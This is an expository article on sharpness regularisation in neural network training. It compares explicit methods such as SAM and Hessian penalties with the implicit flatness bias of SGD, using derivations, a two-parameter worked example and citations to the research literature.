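# Explicit sharpness regularisation (SAM and Hessian penalties) compared with the implicit flatness bias of SGD

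## Background: curvature of the loss, flat minima, and two kinds of regularisation

Sharpness regularisation steers the training of a neural network towards flat regions of its loss, where small changes to the network's parameters barely change how well it fits the training data. Researchers use it mainly because they have long suspected that networks in flat regions make fewer mistakes on new data. The best-known explicit method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training algorithm, also tends to end in fairly flat regions, although its objective has no term that rewards flatness.

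### Loss, step size and batch size

A network has p adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, which together form a vector w. For each of n training examples a function ℓᵢ(w) measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer. The training loss is the average:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

Gradient descent lowers this loss by many small moves against the gradient ∇L, the vector of slopes:

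w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The factor η is the step size, usually called the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient for one step requires a pass through all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead averages the gradients of b randomly drawn examples, where b is the batch size. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. The noise shrinks as b grows and disappears at b = n, where the method becomes full-batch gradient descent. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give the usual batch size as 32 to 512 examples.

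The goal of training is high test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. A network generalises well when its performance on the training data carries over to these new examples. Many different parameter settings can bring a large network's training loss to about zero, but some generalise much better than others, so test accuracy depends on which of them a training run reaches.

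### The Hessian, its top eigenvalue and its trace

The gradient describes slope. Curvature is the business of the Hessian H, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to pairs of parameters. For a small displacement δ,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the last term alone determines how fast the loss rises. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

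Comparing minima by all p eigenvalues of the Hessian is impractical, so researchers summarise them in one number. The sharpness, λ_max, is the largest eigenvalue, and a step of length ρ in the worst direction raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ_max. The Hessian trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the eigenvalues, and a step of length ρ in a random direction raises the loss by about ½ρ²Tr(H)/p on average. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) use both expansions in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* to show that different flatness objectives favour different minima.

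The largest eigenvalue λ_max and the average curvature Tr(H)/p can differ greatly. A minimum with one steep direction and a million flat ones has a large λ_max and a tiny average curvature. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, note that Tr(H)/p ≤ λ_max ≤ Tr(H). These bounds are tight for a toy model but very loose for a network with billions of parameters. Xu and colleagues also use "sharpness" to mean the trace, but it is more common, and safer, to reserve the word for λ_max.

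### Why the minima form a manifold

When a network has more parameters than training examples, the minima of its loss usually form continuous surfaces, whereas a typical function of many variables has isolated minima. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, explains this by counting dimensions. Suppose the network has one output and a smooth activation function (the non-linear function that each unit applies). Fitting one training example exactly is one equation in the network's p parameters, and its solutions generally form a surface of dimension p − 1. Each further example generally removes another dimension, so the set of parameter settings that fit all n examples, where the loss is zero, has dimension p − n. Cooper proves that this holds, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The proof leaves open that the set is empty, but a separate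 construction rules that out for feedforward networks whose last hidden layer has at least n units.

This set is the manifold of minima, and an optimiser can move along it without changing the training loss. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) starts from a network just large enough to reach zero loss, whose minima are separate points, and shows that adding one neuron to each layer joins them into a single connected manifold.

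Cooper also shows that the Hessian on this manifold has exactly n positive eigenvalues and p − n zeros wherever the n surfaces cross cleanly. Every point on the manifold therefore has the same number of level directions, but the size of the positive eigenvalues varies from point to point. The argument about flat and sharp minima is about this variation.

### An example with two parameters

Take a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, and train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

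L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

The loss is zero on the curve uv = 1, as expected from the counting argument for two parameters and one example. The curve has a mirror-image branch, with both weights negative, that behaves identically. On the curve, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, u² + v². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, and the other to the direction perpendicular to it.

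The table gives three points on the curve, with the loss after a move of length 0.1 straight across.

| Point (u, v) | Sharpness u² + v² | Loss after a move of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (2, 1/2) | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| (4, 1/4) | 16.06 | 0.081 |

On this curve the sharpness is u² + v², the squared distance from the origin. The flattest minimum is therefore the balanced one, u = v = 1, and there is no sharpest minimum, because the sharpness grows without limit as one weight grows and the other shrinks. Similarly, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves that, for the models it treats, every non-zero Hessian eigenvalue grows without bound as one moves out along the manifold.

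This loss has become a standard test case because it is easy to solve. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (Chen and Bruna, 2022) studies it with a general target in place of 1, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) works out its gradient-descent dynamics in detail. However, the Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue at every minimum, so its sharpness and trace are equal there, and the example cannot distinguish a method that lowers sharpness from one that lowers the trace.

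### How flatness came to be linked with test accuracy

The idea goes back to *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe, because many of them can be stored at low precision, whereas at a sharp minimum a small rounding error ruins the fit. Under the minimum description length principle, the model with the shortest description, among those that fit the data, should generalise best.

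Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) added a flatness term to the training error. The term is based on the largest box around the weight vector within which the network's outputs hardly change, and it falls as the box's volume grows. A constant multiplying the term sets the trade-off between flatness and fit. They tested the method on a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no classifier could get below 9.27 per cent error. Ten ordinarily trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while ten networks with the same starting weights and the flatness term ended at most 0.25 points above it. This was a toy problem by later standards, but the method was an explicit flatness regulariser well before flatness arising without a penalty received much attention.

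That second observation became prominent with Keskar and colleagues in 2016. They trained six image and speech networks with batches of 256 and with batches of a tenth of the training set, from five random starts each, until the loss stopped improving. Large batches gave lower test accuracy on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 points, although training accuracy was similar in most cases. To compare the minima, they measured how much the loss could rise inside a tiny box around each solution, because computing the Hessian's eigenvalues would have taken too much computation. On one convolutional network the measure was about 9 for small batches and 925 for large ones, and across the six networks it was typically 10 to 100 times higher for large batches. Even the sharp minima were steep only in a small subspace, about 5 per cent of the directions in their example.

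Their explanation was that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the parameters out of sharp basins and lets them settle only in wide ones. The experiment suggests this but does not establish it, since it shows only that batch size, sharpness and test accuracy vary together, and it used Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each parameter. Large batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data, and follow-up work examined this effect. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) studied the gap in test accuracy between large and small batches, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes evidence that the gap comes from the small number of updates and disappears once the number is adjusted. The survey also cites training on ImageNet, a large image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 and no loss of accuracy, after raising the step size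 in proportion to the batch and warming it up gradually at the start of training. So the accuracy loss reported in 2016 was not inevitable with large batches, but research on the correlation between sharpness and test accuracy continued.

Researchers dispute whether flatness causes good generalisation. The two-parameter example illustrates the main objection, since (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) compute the same function, and so have the same test accuracy, but one is eight times as sharp as the other. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the same rescaling works in networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs and zero negative ones. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, constructed convex problems in which a flat minimum generalises badly and a sharp one well. Defenders of the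 link have moved to measures meant to be unaffected by rescaling, such as the "relative flatness" discussed in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026).

### Implicit and explicit bias

When a whole manifold of parameter settings fits the data, the one that training reaches depends on biases that can be explicit or implicit. Wen and colleagues call a bias explicit if it follows solely from successfully minimising a regularised loss, whatever the optimiser. A bias is implicit if the algorithm tends to reach some minima rather than others and the loss does not encode that preference. Replacing the optimiser with another that minimises the same objective equally well therefore preserves an explicit bias but may remove an implicit one.

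Their example of an explicit bias is the ℓ2 penalty, a multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector. On the two-parameter loss the objective becomes

½(uv − 1)² + (γ/2)(u² + v²)

where γ is the regularisation strength. For a given product uv the penalty is smallest when u = v, and a line of algebra puts the minimum at u = v = √(1 − γ) for γ below 1. Any optimiser that finds a minimum of this objective lands on the balanced point or its mirror image, wherever it started. It also lands slightly off the manifold: with γ = 0.1 the product uv is 0.9 instead of 1, and the training loss is 0.005 instead of zero. In this particular model u² + v² is the Hessian trace, so the ℓ2 penalty happens to be a flatness penalty too. In a real network the two are different things.

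Without the penalty, gradient descent can still have an implicit bias toward flatter minima. With infinitely small steps, it leaves u² − v² unchanged, so an unbalanced start leads to an unbalanced and therefore sharp minimum. With finite steps, Hofmann's identity shows that each update multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². While the fit is imperfect and the steps are not too large, the imbalance shrinks slightly with each update, and gradient descent ends at a flatter point than it would with infinitely small steps. This bias comes from the update rule rather than the loss, and it changes with η.

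SAM has both an explicit and an implicit bias towards flat minima. It aims to minimise the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters, and for small ρ this objective explicitly favours minima with the smallest λ_max. That bias takes hold only once the optimiser has brought the objective to within order ρ² of its minimum, which is a demanding condition when ρ is small. In practice, SAM takes the gradient at a single point a distance ρ uphill, which requires less computation. Wen and colleagues prove that the full-batch version of this update still lowers λ_max, but the effect is at least partly implicit because it depends on the update rule. Other optimisers applied to the loss at the uphill point would favour different minima.

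Xu and colleagues split the curvature of a learned solution into the least that any solution of the task must have and an excess that depends on the learning algorithm. Either kind of regularisation can influence only the excess. In the two-parameter model the least possible curvature is 2, and the excess at (4, 1/4) is about 14. Xu and colleagues also caution against assuming that SGD always reduces the excess. In their solvable model, a deep linear network with noisy labels, SGD favours minima where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch, and these are the flattest minima only when the label noise is equally strong in every output dimension.

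SGD's tendency towards flatness, where it holds, comes from the step size η and the batch size, which a practitioner must choose anyway. These settings also affect the speed and stability of training, so they cannot be chosen for flatness alone. An explicit method adds a separate setting, ρ for SAM or a coefficient such as γ for a penalty, which in principle can be tuned without changing η. If SGD already prefers flat minima, what does the extra setting add, and how much tuning does it need?

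## Implicit penalties from small steps and gradient noise

When the steps are small, SGD's step size and gradient noise each act like a penalty added to the training loss. Theory gives the strength of the step-size penalty as a formula in the learning rate η, and that of the noise penalty as a formula in η and the batch size b, so both can be compared with the strength of an explicit regulariser.

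### The modified loss of gradient descent

As the step size shrinks to zero, gradient descent traces a smooth curve, the gradient flow, which heads straight down the slope at every moment:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

A step of finite size follows the slope at its starting point even though the slope changes along the way, so it lands slightly off this curve. Numerical analysts commonly study such errors with backward error analysis. They find a slightly different flow whose curve passes closer to the actual steps, then use the difference between the two flows to describe the error. Barrett and Dherin (2020) applied this method to gradient descent in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*.

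The calculation is short. Starting from w, the gradient flow reaches after time η, to second order,

w − η∇L + ½η²H∇L

whereas a gradient descent step ends at w − η∇L. The gap is ½η²H∇L. Now add a correction ηf₁ to the velocity of the flow. Over a time η the correction shifts the end point by η²f₁, which closes the gap if f₁ = −½H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this correction equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected flow is therefore also a gradient flow, on the modified loss

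L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

One step of gradient descent with step size η differs from gradient flow on L by order η², but from gradient flow on L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² by only order η³. To this accuracy, gradient descent behaves as if its loss included a penalty on the squared gradient norm. Higher powers of η add further corrections, and the expansion breaks down as η approaches the largest stable step size.

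In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how far gradient descent steps deviate from gradient flow and regressed these deviations on the gradient of the proposed penalty. The regression recovered the penalty coefficient that Barrett and Dherin had derived.

Barrett and Dherin also looked for the effect in neural networks, training five-layer networks on the MNIST handwritten digits at six widths and seven step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.5. Among the networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those trained with larger steps tended to have smaller average squared gradients at the moment of best test accuracy, and higher test accuracy. This agrees with the theory, but step size also affects training in other ways, so these correlations alone cannot show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

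### The penalty on the two-parameter loss

For L = ½(uv − 1)² the gradient is (uv − 1)(v, u), and the modified loss is

½(uv − 1)² + (η/4)(uv − 1)²(u² + v²)

Barrett and Dherin used this model as their first test. Away from the minima, the penalty is larger where u² + v² is larger, so it pushes the path towards balanced weights. Along the modified flow, the imbalance u² − v² decays at the rate η(uv − 1)². Over one step of duration η, this multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − η²(uv − 1)². This is the exact factor for gradient descent given in the Background, so the modified loss accounts for the flattening in this model.

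The push lasts only while the fit is imperfect. The table shows where gradient descent ends when it starts at (2, 0), a point with product uv = 0 and imbalance 4.

| Step size η | Sharpness at the final minimum |
|---|---|
| Infinitely small | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.42 |
| 0.4 | 3.65 |

The flattest minimum has sharpness 2, and even η = 0.4, which is close to the largest stable value here, covers only about a third of the distance. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, explain why the effect is modest. The final imbalance is approximately the initial one times exp(−η²Σ(uv − 1)²), where the sum is over all steps. The sum is small when the loss falls quickly, so faster convergence leaves less time for flattening. The imbalance reaches zero only if η exactly equals 1/|uv − 1| at some step.

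Every minimum has uv = 1, and the penalty is zero there. A run that starts at (4, 1/4), with sharpness 16.06, stays there because neither the loss nor the penalty has a slope at that point. More generally, Barrett and Dherin prove that local minima of L remain local minima of L̃, so the penalty influences which minimum a run reaches but offers no way out of it afterwards.

### The mini-batch version

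Smith, Dherin and colleagues extended the analysis to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). They assume the usual practice of shuffling the data and using each example once per epoch, so an epoch has m = n/b steps, one for each mini-batch. Here g_k and H_k are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch k.

SGD evaluates the gradient of batch j at a point that the earlier batches have already shifted. The shift changes that gradient by −ηH_j times the sum of the earlier gradients, so after one epoch the parameters stand at

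w − mη∇L + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k

plus terms of order m³η³. The double sum depends on the order of the batches. On average over all orders, each pair of batches appears as often one way round as the other, and the double sum becomes half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k:

½m²H∇L − ½ Σ_k H_k g_k

Multiplied by η², the term ½m²H∇L is the second-order term of the plain gradient flow on L over a time mη. The other term is the bias that SGD adds. Because H_k g_k is half the gradient of ‖g_k‖², the average SGD path follows the gradient flow on

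L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4) · (1/m) Σ_k ‖g_k‖²

The strength is η/4 again, but now the penalty falls on the mean squared norm of the mini-batch gradients. A mean square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Averaged over the ways of dividing the data into batches, the modified loss is therefore

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + [(n − b)/(n − 1)] · (η/4b) · Γ

where Γ is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and the full gradient. The full-batch part depends on η alone. The variance part depends on η/b, as long as b is much smaller than n, and it disappears at b = n. With small batches the variance part usually dominates, and then doubling both η and b leaves the implicit regularisation roughly unchanged. Smith and colleagues observed this in a Wide-ResNet, an image-recognition network, trained for 6,400 epochs on the CIFAR-10 images. Runs with the same η/b reached similar test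 accuracy, provided the batch was not too large.

The ratio η/b also governs the amount of random motion in SGD, so this result could come from either a finite-step penalty or noise alone. To separate them, Smith and colleagues took n small consecutive gradient steps on each mini-batch before drawing the next one. For a given total movement per batch, this keeps the noise the same to leading order but divides the strength of the penalty by n. With a batch size of 32 and 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy over all step sizes fell from 93.5 per cent for ordinary SGD to 88.8 per cent for 16 small steps per batch, despite 16 times as many updates. Smaller n remained better when they tuned the step size and the number of epochs separately for each n. For this network and dataset, the finite step seems to matter more than the random motion itself.

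The derivation describes only the average over shuffles, not a single run, and it needs mη = nη/b to be small. Smith and colleagues call this an extreme approximation. Their best step size on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, was 2⁻⁶ at batch size 32, so nη/b was about 24. The formula still predicted their results better than its formal conditions justify, and the neglected terms may well contribute to those results. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) extends the analysis by computing the deviation from full-batch descent over an epoch or less at a time. It also finds a penalty on a weighted trace of the gradient covariance, relative to both full-batch descent and SGD that samples with replacement.

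### When gradient noise survives at the minimum

A network that fits every training example exactly has zero gradient on each example, and therefore on every mini-batch. The SGD penalty, like the full-batch penalty, is then zero on the whole manifold of minima, and SGD started at any of these minima does not move.

The situation changes if the labels conflict. Suppose that the two-parameter model sees its single example twice, once with target 1 + σ and once with target 1 − σ. No parameter setting fits both. The average loss is ½(uv − 1)² plus a constant, so the minima are the same curve uv = 1 as before. But on that curve the two examples have gradients −σ(v, u) and +σ(v, u), which cancel in the full-batch gradient and have squared norm σ²(u² + v²) each. With a batch size of 1, the penalty on the manifold is

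(ησ²/4)(u² + v²)

This is proportional to the Hessian trace and reaches its lowest value on the manifold at the balanced point, so the penalty now distinguishes between minima.

The solvable model of Xu and colleagues is based on this penalty in the limit of infinitesimal η. In their model, all the minima that the penalty selects have the same sharpness, wherever training started. The two-parameter model has a single output, so it cannot show the drift towards sharper minima that unequal label noise causes in theirs. When Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent during such a drift, the sharpening stopped, as expected if mini-batch noise drives it.

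### How label noise moves SGD along the manifold

The cleanest theory concerns a deliberately noisy variant, label-noise SGD, which adds a fresh random number of mean zero to each label every time it uses the example. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that a zero-error solution attracts this algorithm only if it is a local minimum, among zero-error solutions, of

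(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where f(xᵢ) is the network's output on example i and the gradient is with respect to the parameters. For half the squared error, this is the Hessian trace at any zero-loss point. They also point out that training on noisy labels is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset with two conflicting copies of each example, as in the case above.

A drift in a fixed direction is surprising at first. On the manifold the full-batch gradient is zero, and the noise has mean zero, so one would expect SGD to wander at random. The explanation of Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, starts from the direction of the noise. If the labels in a batch of size b have noise of variance σ², each step adds a random kick with covariance

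(η²σ²/b) · G,  where G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The matrix G is the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, which is what would remain if one replaced the network by its linear approximation. The rest of the Hessian is proportional to the errors on the individual examples and disappears at zero loss. Label noise therefore pushes only in the curved directions, harder where the curvature is greater, and never directly along the manifold.

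The curvature pulls the parameters back. In a direction with curvature h, a step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh and then adds a kick of variance ηλh, where λ = ησ²/b. The displacement behaves like a ball on a spring under random blows, which probabilists call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Its variance V settles where the loss and gain balance:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + ηλh,  so V = λ/(2 − ηh)

For small η this is λ/2, whatever the curvature. Directions with higher curvature receive more gradient noise, but the gradient also pulls the parameters back more strongly, and the two effects cancel.

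The drift comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the curvature changes from place to place. Because the parameters are almost never exactly on the manifold, what matters is the average gradient over the fluctuations. The linear term averages to zero, since the displacements are as often positive as negative. The quadratic term does not. With variance λ/2 in every curved direction, the component of the average gradient along the manifold is that of

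½ · (λ/2) · ∇Tr(H) = (λ/4)∇Tr(H)

A ball that jitters by a fixed distance across a valley has a higher average loss where the walls are steep, so on average it moves towards the part of the valley with gentler walls. These tiny shifts add up because no slope along the valley floor opposes them.

In the two-parameter example, each update with a noisy target still multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r is the current error. Without label noise, r goes to zero and the flattening stops, but with label noise r² stays near σ², so the imbalance keeps shrinking by a factor of about 1 − η²σ² per step. This matches the rate from the drift formula when b = 1.

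The drift is slow. Suppose η = 0.02, σ = 0.5 and training starts at the minimum (2, ½), where the sharpness is 4.25. An initial error in the fit would shrink by about 8 per cent a step, so roughly fifty steps would remove 99 per cent of it. Halving the imbalance takes nearly 7,000 steps and reduces the sharpness to 2.74. After about 22,000 steps the sharpness is 2.03, close to its lowest value of 2. Meanwhile, the parameters jitter across the curve by about 0.05.

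Blanc and colleagues saw the same separation of time scales when they used SGD, initialised at the identity matrix, to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. Training error quickly reached zero with or without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise but eventually fell to zero with it, over a time inversely proportional to η².

Their proof, though, covers only a small neighbourhood of one minimum. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to the order of 1/η² steps, long enough for SGD to travel a substantial distance. They project the parameters onto the manifold by following the gradient flow from the current point to its end, and track how this projected point moves as η goes to zero. If the noise covariance on the manifold is cH for a constant c, the projected point follows

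−¼∇Tr(cH)

restricted to directions along the manifold, with time measured in units of 1/η² steps. In the limit the random part of the motion along the manifold vanishes and only the drift remains.

Li and colleagues also proved that the drift helps on new data in one model, a linear regression with d input features, of which only κ matter, and weights that are differences of squared parameters. In this model, the trace penalises the absolute size of the regression weights, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Label-noise SGD recovers the right weights from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while gradient descent needs a number proportional to d if it starts from very large parameters, where the model behaves almost like its linear approximation.

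### The strength and the regulariser

Damian and colleagues allow larger steps, up to a fixed fraction of the stability limit. They prove that label-noise SGD, started close to a solution with almost zero loss, comes near an approximate stationary point of L + λR, where

λ = ησ²/b

R(w) = −(1/2η) Tr log(1 − (η/2)H)

Here log is the matrix logarithm, so R is a sum over the Hessian's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue h contributes

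h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …

As η goes to zero, only h/4 remains and R becomes ¼Tr(H). The total penalty is then (ησ²/4b)Tr(H), the same expression as the mini-batch penalty for two conflicting labels, although the derivations are quite different.

The strength λ is proportional to η/b, but the step size η also changes the shape of R. At larger η the higher powers of h count for more, so R penalises the largest eigenvalues more heavily. As η approaches 2/λ_max, R grows without limit and the contribution of λ_max dominates, so the penalty shifts from the trace towards the sharpness. Momentum with coefficient β raises the strength to ησ²/(b(1 − β)), which is ten times its value without momentum at the common setting β = 0.9.

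Damian and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They first produced two solutions that fit the training data perfectly but generalise badly. One came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76 per cent test accuracy. The other had 48 per cent and came from making the network memorise random labels before training it on the true ones. They then continued from each solution with SGD at batch size 256, flipping labels at random with probability 0.2. Test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from a random start for the first solution, and to within one point of it for the second. The Hessian trace fell during this training, and fell more with larger step sizes. Since mini-batch SGD without label noise would have remained at either solution, the experiment shows that label noise can move a network along its minima. It does not settle whether the lower trace caused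 the gain in test accuracy.

### What the trace result assumes

The argument requires small steps, a loss near zero and a noise covariance proportional to the Hessian. Label noise with squared error meets the last condition by construction, but ordinary mini-batch noise may not. With squared error and a perfect fit, mini-batch noise vanishes. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, the gradient reaches zero on every example only as the weights grow to infinity, so some noise always remains, but it weakens as the fit improves.

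Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, show that SGD's noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, as is commonly assumed, only under conditions that real networks usually violate. The units also give reason to doubt this assumption. The noise covariance scales with the square of the loss and the Hessian with the loss, so the constant of proportionality must have the units of the loss. With label noise, σ² is that constant, but ordinary SGD has no such fixed number.

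Within individual fully connected layers, Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient noise in a direction grows as a power of its curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy. They also found that the main directions of the noise roughly match the eigenvectors of the Hessian. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in different Hessian directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 when they rotated the noise at random. If the balance between gradient noise and the pull of curvature still holds, an exponent above 1 means larger fluctuations in directions of higher curvature. The resulting drift would then give large eigenvalues more weight than the trace does.

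For general noise, the drift may not lower any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues show that it locally reduces a weighted sum of curvatures, but the weights depend on the noise and the Hessian at the current point, so they change as the parameters move. They construct an example in which mini-batch SGD circles forever along the manifold. Li and colleagues study noise of equal strength in all directions, which makes the parameters diffuse along the manifold while the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues instead of the sum of the eigenvalues.

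Smith and colleagues note that if gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare steps are extremely large, the variance Γ in their modified loss may be infinite, which would leave the penalty undefined. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists such noise among the reasons why ordinary training does not resemble a simple system settling at a fixed temperature.

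The result is also specific to plain SGD. Adam rescales each parameter's step, which changes both the noise and the pull back to the manifold. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) proves that under label noise Adam stops drifting only where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries is stationary along the manifold. On the two-parameter loss that sum is |u| + |v|, which is still smallest at the balanced minimum. In a larger network, the minimum with the smallest sum need not have the smallest trace.

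## Limits that a finite step size puts on sharpness

The modified losses in the last section come from expansions that assume a small step size η, and these break down as η nears the largest stable value. Even then, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/η. When neural networks are trained on the full batch, the sharpness usually rises until it reaches this limit, after which the step size determines it almost exactly.

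### The limit 2/η

Take a loss with one parameter and constant curvature h, L(x) = ½hx². A gradient descent step gives

x ← x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

The distance to the minimum shrinks if the factor 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which for positive h means h < 2/η. If h is below 1/η, x approaches the minimum from one side. If h is between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than it started. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther away, so the distance grows exponentially.

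A quadratic loss splits into independent one-parameter problems along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, so gradient descent with step size η converges only if every eigenvalue is below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges at a step size of 0.09, where the limit is about 22, and diverges at 0.11, where it is about 18. The smaller eigenvalue doesn't affect the outcome, so this is a limit on the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, whereas label noise at small step sizes acts on the trace. Polyak momentum, the usual kind, with coefficient β raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9.

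Close to a minimum, the quadratic approximation to a network's loss determines whether small errors grow. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.2, the sharpness limit is 10. The table shows gradient descent started near three minima, each time with v increased slightly so that uv = 1.01.

| Minimum beside the start | Sharpness there | Factor on the error at each step | Sharpness where the run ends |
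|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1/3) | 9.11 | −0.82 | 9.11 |
| (3.2, 0.3125) | 10.34 | −1.07 | about 9.7 |
| (4, 1/4) | 16.06 | −2.21 | about 2.0 |

Near (3, 1/3) the error alternates in sign and shrinks to zero. Near (4, 1/4) it more than doubles with each step, and the loss rises from 0.00005 to about 14 within nine steps. The imbalance u² − v² shrinks faster when the error is larger, so errors this large balance the weights within a few steps. This stops the loss from rising further, and the run ends near the flattest minimum. The middle row shows a milder case, in which the oscillation grows until the sharpness drops below 10. The sharpness keeps falling as the oscillation fades, and ends about as far below 10 as it started above.

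The sudden rise and fall of the loss in the last row is a catapult. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies catapults on a family of losses that share this curve of minima but grow at different rates away from it. It proves that gradient descent with a large step ends with a sharpness just under 2/η, within a margin of order η, when the loss grows slowly, and at most about 1/η when it grows fast. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that neural networks end just below the 2/η limit, while matrix factorisation, of which the two-parameter loss is the smallest case, often ends well below it. The limit therefore rules out the sharpest minima in both cases, but for the two-parameter loss it does not determine which of the others a run reaches.

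### Mini-batch noise tightens the limit

Each mini-batch has its own Hessian, so the curvature that affects SGD varies from step to step. Suppose the single training example is replaced with two, whose inputs have squares 0.5 and 1.5 and whose targets equal their inputs. The average loss is still ½(uv − 1)², so full-batch gradient descent behaves as before, and every minimum fits both examples exactly. At a minimum with sharpness S, the two examples have curvatures 0.5S and 1.5S. At (3, 1/3), with η = 0.2 and a batch size of 1, a step on the flatter example multiplies the error by 0.09 and a step on the steeper one multiplies it by −1.73. The mean of the squared factors is 1.5, so the expected squared error under SGD grows by half at each step, even though full-batch gradient descent is stable at this minimum.

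In general, if a batch has curvature h_B along the one curved direction, SGD multiplies the expected squared error by E[(1 − ηh_B)²], where E is the average over batches. This factor is below 1 exactly when

S + Var(h_B)/S < 2/η

When SGD draws examples independently, the variance of h_B is proportional to 1/b, so the maximum sharpness at which SGD is stable falls as the batch shrinks. In the example, this maximum is 10 for the full batch, 9.4 at b = 4 and 8 at b = 1.

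This criterion concerns an average, and a typical run at (3, 1/3) still converges, because a step on the flatter example removes far more error than a step on the steeper one adds. The average grows because SGD occasionally draws the steeper example many times in a row. In a real network, such a rare streak can move the parameters out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

Wu, Ma and E analysed the linear stability of minima under SGD in 2018, and Wu, Wang and Su proved in 2022 that the Frobenius norm of the Hessian at every linearly stable minimum obeys a bound that depends on b/η (both reviewed in Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026, *SGD at the Edge of Stability*). The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so it is never smaller than λ_max, and a bound on it limits curvature in every direction, not only the steepest.

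### Full-batch training climbs to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that sharpness rises during training, which they call progressive sharpening, so the stability limit can matter in practice. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent on the squared error. With η = 2/600, small enough to keep the run stable throughout, the sharpness rose almost continually until the network reached 99 per cent training accuracy. In a larger convolutional network trained by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

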